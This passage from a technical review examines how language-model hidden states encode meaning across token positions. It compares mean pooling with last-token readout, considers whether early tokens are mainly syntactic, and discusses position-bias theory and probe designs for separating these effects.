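Averaging could help because the tokens hold different parts of the meaning, or because they hold the same part with different noise. Wang and colleagues favour the first explanation. To test whether averaging raises alignment automatically, they added random noise to the mean vectors 100 times. The original mean had higher alignment than the noisy versions when captions were paired with the correct images, but not when the pairs were shuffled.

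This control shows that averaging doesn't raise the measure when the vectors are unrelated to the images, but it doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. If every token held the same $m$ plus unrelated noise, averaging would remove noise and raise alignment for the correct pairs, and shuffling would still eliminate that increase.

Two other experiments are more informative. In the first, Wang and colleagues mixed the averages from three answers to the same prompt, and the mixtures aligned better than any single answer. Either explanation predicts this. In the second, they mixed the averages from captions of three different regions of the same image, and the gain was greatest. Because the captions described different things, their vectors very likely held different information. But the tokens within one answer may share much more information than separate descriptions do. The long-range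 predictability that Acevedo and colleagues found suggests that they share a lot.

Averaging over more tokens also does not always improve alignment. When Qwen3-14B processed answers written by another model, OLMo3-7B-Think, alignment rose and then fell as later tokens entered the average. Wang and colleagues suggest that these later tokens added information that conflicted with that stored in Qwen3. For example, OLMo3 had placed the Dublin power station in Ontario.

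### How the measurements hide outliers

Before computing alignment, Wang and colleagues clip the pooled vectors at the 95th percentile of absolute values and rescale them to length one. After clipping, a coordinate of 1,000 produced by a massive activation would be no larger than many ordinary coordinates. Their main results are also unlikely to include the first-token outlier, because they leave out the prompt and use the final layer, where most models have already cancelled the largest values.

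Acevedo and colleagues go further when they join tokens together, keeping only the sign of each number, so 1,000 and 0.1 both become 1. When they average tokens, they clip and rescale as Wang and colleagues do. These choices are reasonable for studying meaning, but neither study shows how well an unclipped average works. A difference-of-means vector computed from raw middle-layer hidden states doesn't have this protection against very large values.

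Ordinary differences in vector length can also affect averages. Wang and colleagues found that tokens with high alignment tended to have longer vectors. A plain mean gives longer vectors more influence, so part of the mean's success may come from implicitly giving more weight to the more informative tokens. Wang and colleagues note that vector length alone does not explain the benefit of mixing.

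### When averaging loses information

A film review that is half praise and half criticism can have the same average along a sentiment direction as a review that expresses no opinion, because the mean keeps the centre of a text's hidden states but not their spread. According to *Why Mean Pooling Works* (Hara, Kurita and colleagues, 2026), averaging loses an important difference when two texts have similar means (first-order statistics) but different covariances (second-order statistics, which describe the spread in each direction). If the means differ, the average still separates the texts. If the means and covariances are both similar, there is little difference in these statistics to lose.

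To measure the loss, they scale each text's hidden states so that the mean has length one, then compute a distance between the means and a distance between the covariances:

$$d_\mu = \tfrac14\,\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2, \qquad d_\Sigma = \tfrac14\,\text{tr}\Big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2\big(\Sigma_1^{1/2}\Sigma_2\Sigma_1^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big).$$

Each text's total variance is the trace $\text{tr}(\Sigma)$, the sum of the diagonal entries of $\Sigma$. If this is at most 2, both distances run from 0 to 1. Hara and colleagues measure the severity of the loss as $(1-d_\mu)\,d_\Sigma$, which they call SOCM, for second-order collapse by mean pooling.

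For example, suppose text A has two tokens with hidden states (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0), and text B has two tokens with hidden states (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1). The texts have no hidden state in common, but both have mean (1, 0, 0), so $d_\mu = 0$. Text A varies only along the second coordinate and text B only along the third, each with variance 1, so $d_\Sigma = (1+1-0)/4 = 0.5$ and SOCM is 0.5. If the means were at right angles and the covariances stayed the same, $d_\mu$ would be 0.5 and SOCM would fall to 0.25.

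Hara and colleagues computed SOCM for 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts. It averaged 0.396 for BERT and 0.018 for GTE-base, a version of BERT fine-tuned to produce text embeddings. Most of the other fine-tuned models also had lower values than their base models. One exception was all-MiniLM-L12-v2, whose value rose from 0.242 to 0.313. Across the 12 models, those with lower SOCM tended to score higher on a benchmark of embedding tasks (rank correlation −0.68). However, several of the models share a base model, and fine-tuning for embeddings could improve the scores and lower SOCM independently.

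Hara and colleagues trace the low values to concentration, where the hidden states of a text lie close to their mean. Attention mixes tokens, which makes their vectors more alike in both BERT and GTE-base. But in the last layer of GTE-base, the differences between incoming vectors are smaller relative to the layer's output than they are in BERT, so the final vectors are closer together. They suggest that fine-tuning encourages this because it optimizes only the averaged vector.

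All 12 models are encoders without a causal mask, so the low values don't show that averaging is safe in a decoder. Wang and colleagues add that concentration can explain why averaging does no harm, but not why alignment keeps rising as the average includes more generated tokens.

The first-token outlier would also break the assumption about total variance. Suppose a coordinate is 1,000 at the first of 100 tokens and 0 at the rest. Its mean is 10 and its variance is 9,900. If this coordinate dominates the mean vector, scaling the hidden states so that the mean vector has length one leaves a variance of 99, far above the limit of 2. Applying SOCM to the middle layers of such a decoder would require removing or clipping the outlier first.

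Concentration also determines how much it matters whether one leaves out the opening. Leaving out $k$ of $T$ tokens moves the average by

$$\mu_{\text{rest}} - \mu = \frac{k}{T-k}\,\big(\mu - \mu_{\text{omitted}}\big).$$

Leaving out 10 of 100 tokens moves the average by 11 percent of the distance between the full average and the average of the omitted tokens. In a model like GTE-base that distance is small, so omitting them makes little difference. In a decoder with a massive activation at the first token, leaving out that one token can change the average more than leaving out the next nine.

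## Whether the early-token signal is syntactic

People who leave out the opening of a text often do so because they think its hidden states reflect grammar more than meaning. This could be true because early tokens hold more grammatical information than later ones, or because they hold no more of it but so little else that grammar makes up a larger share. There is little evidence that early tokens hold more grammatical information, and some reason to think they hold less.

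### Why comparing layers does not settle the question

The idea that syntax comes before meaning is based largely on research on layers, where "before" means at a lower layer, not at an earlier token. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) found that the layers most responsible for different tasks in BERT follow a regular order. Part-of-speech tagging comes lowest, followed by parsing, recognizing names, working out who did what to whom, and finally linking expressions that refer to the same thing.

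Even this order depends on the examples. *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend, 2021) repeated the analysis while tracking how many tokens each prediction spans. At every span length, parsing used lower layers than name recognition. But if the parsing examples all span nine or more tokens and the names only three to five, parsing appears to use higher layers than name recognition. Varying the span lengths could produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) also questions the neat ordering, based on a closer analysis of part-of-speech tagging.

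A word cannot have a grammatical link to something ten words back until the eleventh word of a text, so early tokens have only short links to preceding words. A probe might do well on early tokens because their grammar is easier rather than because their hidden states encode more grammatical information.

Grammatical information also does not fade as meaning builds up through the layers. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) trained probes on 25 models to read a word's inflection (such as plural or past tense) and its dictionary form. In English, accuracy for inflection stayed near 0.9 to 1.0 at every depth, while accuracy for the dictionary form started at 0.8 to 1.0 and fell. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that token identity was hardest to read in the middle layers and partly recovered later.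 Scores on several tests of meaning also dipped in the middle layers, so the loss of token identity did not bring a gain in meaning. Even if later token positions did resemble later layers, that would not show that they hold less syntax.

### Sentences with the same grammar

Acevedo and colleagues tried more directly to separate syntax from meaning in DeepSeek-V3. They used 2,098 English sentences written by language models, each 6 to 10 words long and following one of 96 part-of-speech sequences, or templates. They compared these with paraphrases and with "syntax twins", which are unrelated sentences with the same template. For example, the twin of "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" was "A clever fox hid behind a bush".

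The similarity score is one minus the average of the Information Imbalance in the two directions, so 0 means unrelated and 1 means that the nearest neighbours are always the same. The similarity between twins stayed above 0.7 at every layer with concatenated token hidden states, and above 0.4 with averaged ones. A score of 0.7 corresponds to an average neighbour rank of about 315 and a score of 0.4 to about 630, compared with about 1,050 by chance.

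They then tried to isolate the two kinds of information. They averaged the vectors of sentences with the same template to get a syntactic centroid, and the vectors of a sentence's translations into six languages to get a semantic centroid. To remove a centroid $S$ from a sentence vector $X$, they subtracted the part of $X$ that lies along it:

$$X' = X - \frac{X \cdot S}{\lVert S \rVert^2}\, S.$$

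If $X$ is (3, 4) and $S$ is (2, 0), this removes (3, 0) and leaves (0, 4).

Removing the syntactic centroid took away much of the similarity between twins. Removing the semantic centroid took away much of the similarity between paraphrases, mainly in the central layers, but left the twins about as similar as before. The table shows the effect on two further tests in DeepSeek-V3, each at its best layer. The first had a linear classifier identify a sentence's template, and the second measured how often the correct paraphrase was among the three closest.

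| Removed from the sentence vector | Correct template | Paraphrase in the closest three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Its semantic centroid | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| A random semantic centroid | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Its syntactic centroid | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| A random syntactic centroid | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Qwen2-7b and Gemma3-12b showed the same pattern. The drop to 0.10 may exaggerate how cleanly this method removes syntax, because each sentence loses the direction that marks its own template. The results also conflict on whether removing syntax damages meaning. Removing it made paraphrases less similar by the neighbour measure, especially in the middle layers, but slightly easier to find in the second test.

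Acevedo and colleagues used only the last six tokens of each sentence for the twins, and the last three for the paraphrases and both tests in the table, so none of these results compares the start of a sentence with its end.

If anything, the study is evidence that late tokens contain plenty of syntax. Using only the last three tokens of a sentence, the classifier identified which of 96 templates the whole sentence followed 85 percent of the time. It may not have recovered much about the opening, since the word classes at the end already rule out many templates.

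### Syntax and meaning at the same token

Acevedo and colleagues suggest that syntax may be encoded mostly in features that change between neighbouring tokens, and meaning in features that change slowly. This would explain why averaging weakens syntactic similarity, and the explanation would apply anywhere in a text.

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, using a network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few features. They trained one group of features to stay similar between adjacent tokens and left the rest free to vary. They plotted both groups for the last 20 tokens of exam questions in Pythia-160m, a small decoder. The stable features grouped tokens by subject and by question, while the others grouped them more by part of speech. Part of speech was therefore easy to see in tokens at the end of a question.

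Bhalla and colleagues also mention a feature in an ordinary autoencoder that responds to "The" at the start of sentences. Sentences begin throughout a text, so this feature isn't evidence for a special signal in early tokens. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) argues that autoencoders favour surface details because they are trained to reconstruct individual tokens. The training gives every position equal weight, so this bias doesn't depend on where a token is.

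A single hidden state can also contain both a word's form and its meaning. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) separates the two in Llama-2-7b. The paper adds up the $W_{OV}$ matrices of 80 attention heads that copy the meanings of earlier words, does the same for 80 heads that copy the exact tokens, and multiplies hidden states by each sum. On analogies such as Athens − Greece + China, where the nearest vector should be Beijing, accuracy rose from 47 percent with the raw hidden states to 80 percent with the matrix from the meaning-copying heads. The matrix from the token-copying heads worked better for changes of form, such as coding − code + dance = dancing.

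These hidden states came from early tokens. For the capital cities, only "She travelled to" came before the word. When Feucht and colleagues left out this phrase, accuracy was slightly higher for common capitals but much lower for currencies, perhaps because a word like "real" is ambiguous on its own. An early token's hidden state can therefore hold much of its word's meaning, so "syntactic" is an incomplete description of it.

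### The case for an early-position effect

There are still good reasons to expect grammar to make up a larger share of the information at the start. Openings use a narrow range of constructions. The five templates that Acevedo and colleagues print as examples all begin with a determiner or a pronoun. A language model proposed these templates, however, so they may not be typical of ordinary text. Words like "The" and "They" have little meaning of their own, so their hidden states may mostly reflect their word class.

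Training a decoder to predict the next token also favours grammatical information in early hidden states. After an opening "The", the model has no topic to go on, so it can predict little more than that a noun or adjective is likely, and which ones are common. After a "the" in the middle of a report on flooding, it can make the same grammatical prediction, but it can also use the topic to predict "river".

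However, this argument concerns grammar's share of the information in a hidden state. The absolute amount of grammatical information may well be lower at the start of a text, because grammar often depends on context too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) gives the example "love is blind", where only the context shows that "love" is a noun. In a decoder, an opening "Love" has the same hidden state in "Love is blind" as in "Love your neighbour". If the word is a noun in 60 percent of the sentences it opens, no probe can identify its part of speech there correctly more than 60 percent of the time. Later in a text, the preceding word often makes the part of speech easy to identify, as in "my love" and "they love".

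Later words can also change which grammatical structure fits the earlier ones. *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* (Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues, 2022) recovers sentence structure from GPT-2 using a probe that estimates the grammatical distance between words. After "Even though the band left the party", the probe treated "party" as the object of "left". If the next word was "went", "party" had to be its subject. The causal mask prevents the hidden states at "left" and "party" from changing, but the probe estimated a shorter distance from "party" to "went" than to "left", so it recovered the correct structure once "went" appeared.

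In a decoder, the hidden state at "John" is the same in "John promised Mary to leave" and "John told Mary to leave", so it can't contain the answer to who does the leaving. In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) tested this kind of relation with 48 items in three languages. A probe on Qwen3-14B identified the person correctly every time, but this score is optimistic because it is the best result over all layers and several combinations of tokens. In Qwen3 models, the probes also stayed accurate through the final layers.

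### Probes at each word of a sentence

A literature search found no study that reports the accuracy of a part-of-speech or parsing probe separately for each token position. *Spying on your neighbors* by Klafka and Ettinger (2020) comes closest. It used five-word sentences such as "The lawyer questioned the judge" and trained a separate probe on the hidden states of each word to predict a property of one particular word, such as whether the subject is singular or plural. One of the models was GPT, the decoder that preceded GPT-2.

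In GPT's final layer, probes for the subject's number, gender and animacy were at chance on the word before the subject, because the causal mask hides later words. On the subject itself, they predicted number and gender almost perfectly, but animacy noticeably less well. Animacy was easier to predict from the verb and the words after it. Similarly, whether a verb works like "melt" (the ice melted) or like "buy" was easier to predict from later words than from the verb itself.

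This somewhat supports the idea that grammar is available before meaning, since number is largely grammatical and animacy is not. But gender also mainly depends on meaning, and the probes could detect it immediately. The difference may instead be whether a property is visible in the word's form, since nouns are marked for number but not for animacy.

Position is also confounded with word class in these sentences, because the first word is always "The" and the second is always a noun. Klafka and Ettinger got similar results when they inserted extra words to change the distances, but the first word was still "The".

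### A test that separates position from layer

A better test would keep the sentence fixed and change only the text before it. For example, "The bank was muddy" could appear on its own, after 20 tokens of other text, and after 200. The earlier text could be about fishing, which helps identify the meaning of "bank", or about chess, which doesn't. One would record every word's hidden state at every layer for many such sentences, then train one probe for part of speech and another for word sense. The gap between the probes' accuracies would measure how "syntactic" a hidden state is, though only changes in the gap would be informative because the two tasks differ in difficulty.

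The explanations for a larger gap at the start of a text make different predictions:

| Explanation | After unrelated text | After relevant text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute position | Gap narrows | Gap narrows by the same amount |
| Missing context | Gap stays about the same | Gap narrows |
| Sentence openings | Gap stays large at the sentence's first words | Gap stays large at the sentence's first words |
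| Layer depth only | Gap differs between layers but not with the text before | Gap differs between layers but not with the text before |

The test should start each input with a BOS token or a word that is then discarded, so that the first token's massive activation doesn't affect the comparison. The probes should train on equal numbers of examples from every position, because a probe trained mostly on late tokens might fail on early ones only because it had few of them to train on. A part-of-speech probe can also succeed by memorizing each word's usual tag. *Transparency at the Source* (2023) prevents this by using different words for training and testing. Li and Subramani instead measure memorization by training a second probe on random labels, one for each word form, and subtracting its accuracy from that of the original probe.

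Adding text before a sentence changes both its position and the number of tokens it can attend to. In a model that adds position vectors to its token embeddings, such as GPT-2, one could also shift the position numbers without adding text. This would make no difference in a rotary model.

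## Whether later tokens hold more of the meaning

The causal mask guarantees that a later token can draw on everything an earlier token could, plus the words in between. It doesn't guarantee that the later token's hidden state contains more of the text's meaning. If $M$ is some aspect of that meaning and $x_1, \dots, x_i$ are the first $i$ tokens, then

$$I(h_i; M) \le I(x_1, \dots, x_i; M),$$

where $I$ stands for mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The right-hand side can only rise or stay the same as $i$ grows. The left-hand side can take any value below that limit, and it can fall from one token to the next.

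A transformer also has little need to copy a full account of the text into every new hidden state. A recurrent network reads a text with a single running state and loses whatever that state leaves out. In a transformer, earlier hidden states remain available, so later tokens can attend to them when needed. In a report on flooding, for example, a hidden state in the tenth paragraph need not contain the river's name if the model can retrieve it from the first paragraph.

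### Accuracy and prediction loss along a text

An obvious test is to train a probe at each position and plot its accuracy, but a rising curve is easy to misread. Suppose a single word decides whether a review is positive or negative, and this word is equally likely to be at any of $T$ positions. Suppose also that a probe can read the answer perfectly from that word and from every token after it, and can only guess before it. At position $i$, the word has already appeared in a share $i/T$ of the reviews, so the accuracy is

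$$\frac{i}{T} + \frac12\Big(1 - \frac{i}{T}\Big) = \frac12 + \frac{i}{2T}.$$

Probe accuracy rises from 55 percent a tenth of the way through the text to 95 percent nine tenths of the way through, although no token after the deciding word holds more of the meaning than any other. Plotting accuracy against distance from the deciding word instead shows a single jump at that word.

Klafka and Ettinger's probes for animacy did better on later words than on the subject itself. This may be because the later words add new evidence rather than because they represent the earlier words more fully. For example, the verb "questioned" is evidence that the subject is a person.

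Prediction loss also changes along a text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 1 in 1,000 gives a loss of 6.9, and a probability of 1 in 10 gives a loss of 2.3. For an ideal predictor, access to one more earlier token never raises the expected loss:

$$H(x_{n+1} \mid x_{n-k}, \dots, x_n) \;\le\; H(x_{n+1} \mid x_{n-k+1}, \dots, x_n),$$

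where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the next token. A good model's average loss should therefore fall along a text, unless the later words are harder to predict for other reasons.

Lower loss at later tokens would show that the model uses the extra context, but not that late hidden states summarize it. If a report mentions the river Severn five times, the later mentions are easier to predict because the model can copy the name from an earlier one, which doesn't require a summary of the report. The next word may also depend on very little of the text, as in a fixed phrase, so a hidden state can predict it well while leaving out almost everything else.

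### Punctuation as a place for summaries

Some tokens may be better places to read a text's meaning because of what they are, not how late they come. The statement "Paris is the capital of Germany" becomes false only at its last word, so no earlier hidden state can reliably show this. The closing period is a natural place to read whether a statement is true because it is the first token after the complete statement and has little meaning of its own that could interfere.

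*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) tested whether models use punctuation in this way. It used patching, which replaces the information at chosen tokens with information from a different text, and measured how much the model's preference between two answers changed. The researchers held the attention patterns fixed so that the model would use the new information as it would have used the original. Patching the phrases before the commas changed the preference by 38 percent, and patching only the commas changed it by 37 percent. The commas therefore mattered about as much as the phrases, although a comma is neither positive nor negative.

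The model relied more on the punctuation when more irrelevant text followed the phrase that expressed a preference. For different amounts of this text, the table shows the effect of patching the periods divided by the effect of patching the phrases before them.

| Irrelevant tokens after the phrase | Effect of periods relative to phrases |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

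A ratio can rise because the periods matter more or because the phrases matter less, and these figures don't distinguish the two. In either case, the model still relied on an earlier period after 22 more tokens, so the useful information had not simply moved to the latest token. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* describes the punctuation as a partial bottleneck because the phrases also kept some direct influence.

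*Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) looked for the layer at which information moves from a sentence to its period. It used interchange interventions, swapping in hidden states from another input and counting how often the model's answer changed to match. In GPT-2, swaps at the first sentence stopped having much effect at about the layer where swaps at the first period had the most effect. A DeepSeek model showed the same pattern at layer 4. The paper's hypothesis is that the transfer happens in the first four layers. The second sentence and its period showed a similar but weaker pattern. In Gemma, swaps at the first period had almost no effect, so not all decoders summarize at periods.

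The same paper set hidden states in GPT-2 to zero. Performance was high when the question mark was the only token left intact at layer 4, but low when only the periods were set to zero. The paper suggests that the many remaining tokens diluted the information at the question mark. Alternatively, some of the periods may have been attention sinks, and zeroing them sent their share of attention to less useful tokens. Swapping is better evidence than zeroing because it leaves a normal hidden state in place.

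If a period has massive activations, its hidden state is nearly the same across inputs, so it is probably a poor summary of the preceding text. Checking the hidden state's norm before probing a punctuation token can catch this problem.

The first period in a long text is an early token. If it summarizes the first sentence, it may hold more of that sentence's meaning than a word 200 tokens later. That would support the view that which token is chosen matters more than how late it appears.

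In chat models, meaning may also be readable at the template tokens that mark the end of a user's message and the start of the reply. Different properties could be readable at different tokens. For instance, the harmfulness of a request might be readable at its last word, while the model's decision to refuse might be readable only just before the reply. The hidden states at both positions can draw on the whole request, so the amount of context could not explain the difference.

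### The last token against the mean

If later hidden states held more of the text's meaning, the last token's hidden state should outperform an average over tokens. Recent comparisons give conflicting results, and much of the difference seems to come from the prompt.

Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026), in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, found a large advantage for the last token. They used 36,308 Reddit comments, each labelled with one of 27 emotions or as neutral, and a prompt that asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to identify the emotion. They clustered the hidden states without using the labels, then measured how well the clusters matched the labels using adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one. Each figure below comes from the best layer, and the two rows use different prompts.

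| Labels | Comment without a prompt | Prompted, final position | Prompted, mean of the comment | Prompted, mean of everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 28 emotion labels | 0.106 | 0.171 | 0.045 | 0.042 |
| 4 sentiment labels | 0.056 | 0.129 | 0.010 | 0.003 |

The comparison favours the final position because the prompt for the 28 labels ends with "Emotion:", followed by any tokens that the chat template adds, so the model has to start naming an emotion where Iyer and colleagues read the hidden state. The tokens of the comment can attend to the instruction before them, but the model doesn't have to name the emotion at those positions.

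Without the prompt, the match fell from 0.171 to 0.106. This is still more than twice the 0.045 for the mean of the comment, so the prompt may not explain the whole gap. The 0.106 apparently also comes from the final position. The fair comparison would be with the mean of an unprompted comment, but there is no figure for that.

The first-token outlier is unlikely to be the main reason the mean did poorly. The comment comes after the instruction, so the mean over the comment excludes the input's first token, yet it did hardly better than the mean over all tokens.

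Averages may also do worse under clustering than they would with a probe, because clustering picks up whichever differences are largest. Averages over short comments might differ mainly by topic while still containing a direction for emotion. Even at the final position, where the clustering match was only 0.171, a linear probe recovered the 28 labels with an F1 of 0.376. Iyer and colleagues don't report probe results for the averages. They tested the pooling rules on only one small model and treat their choice of rule as a methodological decision.

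Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, used probes to compare pooling rules and found much smaller gaps. They used 2,000 sentences from company reports and news for each of three topics: environmental, social and governance (ESG). Each probe combined linear classifiers from nearly every layer. Besides the last token and the mean, they tried max pooling, which keeps the largest value of each coordinate across the tokens. The table shows accuracy on two topics for three of their four models.

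| Model | Environmental: last / mean / max | Social: last / mean / max |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.945 / 0.944 / 0.947 | 0.904 / 0.912 / 0.921 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.951 / 0.942 / 0.950 | 0.903 / 0.911 / 0.922 |
| Qwen-3-14B | 0.943 / 0.940 / 0.945 | 0.905 / 0.917 / 0.920 |

The last token had the best score on environmental sentences, but by only 0.1 percentage points, and max pooling was slightly ahead in two of the three models. On social topics, max pooling led the last token by 1.5 to 1.9 points, and the mean also beat the last token in every model. Max pooling had the best governance score, 0.864, against 0.860 for the last token in the same model. The confidence intervals are about ±1 point for the environmental and social topics and ±1.5 for governance, so only the social results suggest a real difference.

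Changing the prompt affected last-token scores more than changing the pooling rule affected most of these scores. Hazenoot and colleagues tried seven versions of the prompt on the governance sentences, including the bare sentence with no question. In Gemma-4-31B-it, the last-token probe scored between 0.830 and 0.878, with its lowest score on the bare sentence, while the mean-pooled probe stayed between 0.854 and 0.870. The mean therefore beat the last token by at least 2.4 points on the bare sentence, and the last token was ahead only with some of the prompts that asked about governance. The test set had only 500 sentences, so these gaps are uncertain, but last-token scores also varied more than mean-pooled scores in the two 8-billion-parameter models.

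In most of these prompts, the question came after the sentence, so the last token could attend to it but the sentence's own words couldn't. The last token might do well because the question leads the model to compute the property there, as with the one-word prompt that more than doubled last-token scores in Lin and colleagues' work. The last token of a text without a question lacks this cue.

Hazenoot and colleagues also tested how well a probe's score reflects the amount of relevant content. They built ten-sentence paragraphs and varied how many sentences were about the topic. Across the models and topics, the rank correlation between this number and the mean-pooled score ranged from 0.82 to 0.93. For environmental content in Gemma-4-31B-it, the correlation was 0.93 with mean pooling and 0.80 with the last token.

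The mean has an advantage here because a linear probe applied to an average adds up contributions from every sentence. The last token probably did worse partly because its prompt was a yes-or-no question, and one sentence about the environment is enough to make the answer yes. Even so, if the last token's hidden state fully represented the paragraph, it would also reflect how many sentences were about the environment.

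### The theory of position bias

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that late hidden states capture the whole text. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a deep enough network of causal attention layers, every token's context comes almost entirely from the first token. A late hidden state would then contain almost no information about the rest of the text.

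Their measure follows attention through all the layers at once. If $A^{(t)}$ is the table of attention weights in layer $t$, counting from 0, then token $j$'s share in the context of token $i$ is

$$P^{(t)}_{ij} = \big(A^{(t)} A^{(t-1)} \cdots A^{(0)}\big)_{ij}.$$

This counts both direct and indirect influence. In "The bank was muddy", the final position can receive information about "The" directly, or through "bank" or "was". With two layers, there are four routes from "The" to the final position but only one from "muddy". Adding layers increases the number of routes faster for earlier tokens, so their combined share grows too.

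The theorem states that $P^{(t)}_{i1}$ tends to 1 as the number of layers grows, and that for every other token

$$P^{(t)}_{ij} \le C\,\big(1 - (j-1)\,\epsilon\big)^t,$$

where $C$ and $\epsilon$ are constants between 0 and 1. It assumes that the query and key matrices stay within a fixed size, as do the products of the value matrices across layers. Softmax then can't reduce any permitted attention weight to zero, so every route stays open. Wu and colleagues also prove that the result holds when each token can attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens, though convergence is slower.

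The result is weak for networks of ordinary depth. The proof requires $\epsilon$ to be smaller than one divided by the number of tokens. For a text of 1,000 tokens, that puts $\epsilon$ below 0.001, so the upper bound on the second token's share falls by at most about 3 percent over 32 layers. The share itself may shrink much faster, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

More importantly, the model in the proof has a single attention head per layer and no residual stream or feed-forward networks. The table gives each word's share in the hidden state at "muddy", with and without a residual stream, assuming every head spreads its attention evenly. In the rows with a residual stream, each layer's new hidden state is half the old one and half the output of attention.

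| Layers | Residual stream | The | bank | was | muddy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | No | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 10 | No | 0.997 | 0.003 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 10 | Yes | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

With two layers and a residual stream, the first and last words have the largest shares and the middle words the smallest. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives a similar U shape more generally. If attention supplies a share $\alpha$ of each new state, the last token keeps a direct share of $(1-\alpha)^H$ after $H$ layers, while repeated mixing gives more weight to the first tokens. After 32 layers, that direct share is negligible if $\alpha = 0.5$ but about 19 percent if $\alpha = 0.05$.

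In this example, the residual stream slows the drift towards the first token but doesn't stop it, because attention keeps supplying half of each new state. If attention's share shrank quickly enough with depth, the other words would keep some influence no matter how many layers were added. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) similarly finds two possible outcomes instead of inevitable collapse, depending on the total amount of attention mixing. Its calculation, which includes the residual stream, closely matched the measured influence of input tokens in 30 combinations of model and dataset. The average error was about 85 percent lower than when the calculation included only attention, which suggests that the theorem of Wu and colleagues describes real models poorly.

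Positional encoding also weakens the pull of the first token. With an encoding like ALiBi, which lowers attention scores by $m$ for each step back, Wu and colleagues find that the most influential tokens are about

$$x^* = \frac{t}{e^m - 1}$$

positions back. With $m = 0.5$, this distance is about 15 tokens when $t$ is 10 and about 46 when $t$ is 30. Rotary encoding has a similar but weaker effect, at least if the model relies on the coordinate pairs that rotate slowly.

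Wu and colleagues tested the theory on small attention-only networks with one head per layer. Each input was a list of eight labelled items, followed by an item whose label the network had to find. They put the same item at two places in the list with different labels and changed which label was correct. Deeper networks did better when the correct label came at the beginning, and positional encoding reduced this bias. Accuracy was lowest in the middle only when the training data favoured both ends of the list, so these patterns depend on training as well as architecture.

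*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025), a review, adds two objections to relying on the last token. The first is that the last token has to compress the whole text into a vector of fixed size. Lee cites a finding by Barbero and colleagues that when two texts differ only in their last token, the hidden states at that token can become arbitrarily similar as the texts get longer. The second is that late tokens have less chance to refine their representations, which Lee calls the runway problem. This wording is slightly misleading, because every token passes through the same number of layers. Information from early tokens has more routes to the end of the text, but their own hidden states get no extra processing.

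This theory describes how strongly each input token influences a hidden state, which is not a measure of meaning. The first token can have a large influence while adding nearly the same vector to every text. Still, the theory is a reason to doubt that a late hidden state represents the whole text evenly. If a report names its subject only in the middle, the last token's hidden state may depend less on that name than on the opening or the final sentence.

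### Rival explanations and how to separate them

At least five explanations are possible when late tokens do better in an experiment, and each predicts a different result if one changes the text or the average.

| Explanation | Change to make | Result if the explanation is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late tokens have more relevant context | Replace the earlier text with unrelated text of the same length | The late tokens lose their advantage |
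| The informative content comes late | Move the informative sentence to the start | Tokens just after that sentence do as well as the last ones |
| Some late tokens summarize | Remove the punctuation or move it | The advantage follows the punctuation |
| A question comes just before the final token | Leave out the question or put it before the text | The final token loses much of its lead |
| Late tokens don't include the first-token outlier | Leave only position 1 out of the average | The average over early tokens catches up |

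Experiments on generated text can't separate the first two, since every token that Wang and colleagues averaged came after the complete caption.

Suppose a review has five sentences, of which only "The food was cold" expresses an opinion. Placing that sentence first or last, and reading the hidden state after the first or the fifth sentence, gives four cases:

| Place of the opinion | Read after sentence 1 | Read after sentence 5 |
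| --- | --- | --- |
| First | Opinion present, little text before | Opinion present, four neutral sentences since |
| Last | Opinion absent | Opinion present, just stated |

The comparison within the top row matters most, because the opinion has already appeared in both cases. If a probe does better after the fifth sentence, later tokens have an advantage that the opinion's position can't explain. If it does worse, the hidden states lose the information as the text moves on to other subjects. Comparing the two cases in the right-hand column shows how much it helps if the opinion was stated recently. An uncontrolled experiment might compare only the top-left case with the bottom-right one, which would mix the two effects.

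A neutral prefix tests for the effects of position and the outlier. One could put 50 tokens about an unrelated subject before the review and average only over the review. Its opening words would then come later in the input and no longer include the first token, but they would have no more of the review before them. If they become as useful as the later words, the problem was their position or the outlier, and averaging over the original review without its first token would separate the two. If they don't, they probably lack relevant context. The prefixes should vary and be unrelated to the labels, so that the probe can't learn anything from them.

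Training a separate probe at each position shows whether the information is present there, while training one probe across all positions shows whether it lies along the same direction everywhere. If separate probes succeed after both the first and the fifth sentence but a shared one fails, both hidden states contain the opinion but along different directions, so averaging them could weaken the signal.

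## How early tokens change an average and a probe

An early token changes an average more when its hidden state is large and the text is short. If the first token has the value $v$ in some coordinate, it adds $v/N$ to that coordinate's average over $N$ tokens. Every other token also adds its value divided by $N$, but ordinary values are small and partly cancel each other.

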